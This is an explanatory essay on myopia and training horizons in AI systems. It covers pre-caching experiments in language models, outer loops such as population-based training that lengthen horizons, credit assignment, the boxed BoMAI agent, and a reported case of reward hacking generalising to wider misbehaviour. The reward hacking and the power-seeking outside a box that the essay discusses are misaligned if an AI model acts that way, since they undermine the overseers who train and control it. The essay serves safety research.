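The researchers first built a task that requires preparation. At each position, a small model receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the model has to return x, and if it is on, the model has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easiest method is to compute the sine of each number as it arrives, although that sine is never needed at that position. Models with ordinary training did this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave each sine a 90% chance of never being used. Their errors were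 below 0.1, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

Ordinary text required much less preparation. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model did better at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but soon fell behind. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. This result is harder to interpret because the Pythia models had already been through ordinary training, and some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of unlearning it. The training passages were also only 64 tokens long.

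How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output contains about later tokens. On text generated by a formal grammar, this computation contained information mainly about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, it also contained a good deal about more distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next one. The same year, Anthropic reported that one of its models picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

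A language model can prepare for later tokens without having an aim that extends beyond the text. Ordinary training adds up the losses over a whole passage, so the passage is the episode in Carlsmith's sense, and preparing for a later token reduces the loss within it. The next input comes from the recorded text whatever the model predicts, so the model can reduce its loss by storing useful information, but not by steering the text towards words that are easy to predict.

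When a model writes its own poem, its early words affect the later ones. It may have learned to plan its rhymes from poets who planned theirs, since predicting such a poem well means working out how a line will end. This supports the point Ngo and Shah agreed on, that a system can learn to look ahead without being rewarded for later results. Evidence of a long-term aim would be different, such as a model giving a worse answer in one conversation to bring about some result in later ones.

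### How an outer loop can lengthen the horizon

A designer can set γ to 0 and still train an agent for later rewards by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
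|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so cooperating is better when γ is above 0.5, and an agent with γ = 0 should defect. A simple learning algorithm with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect.

The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%, and the learning rates change slightly at random. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although each still used γ = 0 for its own updates. Selection compared learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. On that step, a learner that always cooperates gets 0 and one that always defects gets −0.5, so selection favoured cooperation. Selecting after every step also favoured cooperation,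 because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so tends to get a higher reward.

Even without an outer loop, γ = 0 did not guarantee myopic behaviour. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tried defection mostly after defecting and cooperation mostly after cooperating, which made cooperation look better than it was. This result required carefully chosen starting conditions. With ordinary ones, the agent always learned to defect.

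One remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that another learner got the benefit of cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, though with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. The remedy didn't help in a simulated news service, where a recommender learned to predict clicks. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster, which could make clicks easier to predict.

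Both environments are very simple, but companies have outer loops too. Suppose a company trains each version of a chatbot on ratings of single replies, then keeps the version whose users stay subscribed longest. This selection rewards effects that take months to appear, even though γ was 0 in each training run, so in Carlsmith's terms it lengthens the episode.

### What credit assignment leaves out

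The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has argued that the method of credit assignment determines what an agent learns to ignore. Suppose the decisive action comes at step 12 and its reward at step 32. If the designer divides experience into 20-step episodes, the learner never connects the two, even with γ = 1. A learned value function could connect them, but only if its estimate of future reward rises at step 12.

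Demski contrasts learning to act with learning to predict. A predictor finds out the right answer after each guess, so it can tell how to correct each mistake. An agent sees what followed the action it took but not what would have followed the alternatives. To decide which action earned a reward, it needs an assumption or a learned model, and its actions get no credit for effects that the assumption or model leaves out. He conjectures that every method of learning to act therefore encourages some form of myopia, but he calls this speculative.

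Shah offered a counterexample. Each time a reward arrives, the learner could credit all its earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. This would require no episodes or model of the world. If the weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each step back, the action at step 12 would be credited with about 12% of the reward at step 32. Some actions would get credit they didn't deserve, but these errors could average out over time. Demski accepted this as a plausible counterexample, though he suspected it works only if the agent keeps returning to similar situations.

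His argument is still useful to designers. To find the horizon of a training process, they have to trace every way a result can change the system, including through the choice of which versions to keep. Training gives an agent no incentive either to produce or to avoid an effect that it gets no credit for. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish removing an incentive for a behaviour from prohibiting the behaviour.

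### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a design in which the agent's aim has a fixed horizon from the start. The agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator leaves the room, the episode ends. At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, BoMAI maximises

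E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁],

so it can plan over the whole episode but gives no weight to later ones. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all its rewards for the episode. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase the total it is maximising.

BoMAI learns by sometimes letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that it defers to the mentor less and less, and that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the agent initially gives some probability to the correct model of its environment and to the correct description of the mentor's behaviour. Meeting this condition means considering an enormous range of possible worlds, so the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

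The safety argument also requires that no information leave the room while the door is closed. Another condition concerns the agent's beliefs, because it plans with the model of the world it considers most probable. If that model incorrectly predicted that events outside the room affect the agent's current reward, the agent would have a reason to influence those events. Cohen and colleagues therefore specify which models the agent considers and the initial weight of each, and they need another assumption to prove that BoMAI will probably become unambitious. The result concerns the long run, so it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in the early episodes.

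BoMAI avoids the problem of Carlsmith's robot because its designers write its aim into the algorithm. A neural network trained on the same rewards in the same room would have no incentive within an episode to seek power outside, but it could still acquire some other aim that happened to earn high reward in the room. The operators could also undo the design by adding an outer loop that kept only the agents whose advice worked well outside the room, because this would select for effects beyond the episode.

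### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

MONA's designers leave single-step hacks to other methods, partly because they consider these hacks less dangerous than multi-step ones. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to hack its training tasks also began to misbehave more broadly. If learning single-step hacks can have the same effect, the harm can extend beyond the step that earned the reward, even when the model is trained with a short horizon.

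The finding is weaker evidence about the horizon of a model's aims. A general tendency to cheat could cause misbehaviour in many situations without any long-range plan. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the training horizon from the effect of learning to hack. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same exploitable tasks, one with γ = 0 and one with γ = 1, until both hacked equally often. They could then compare how the copies behave on other tasks, especially those in which misbehaviour brings a benefit only after many steps.
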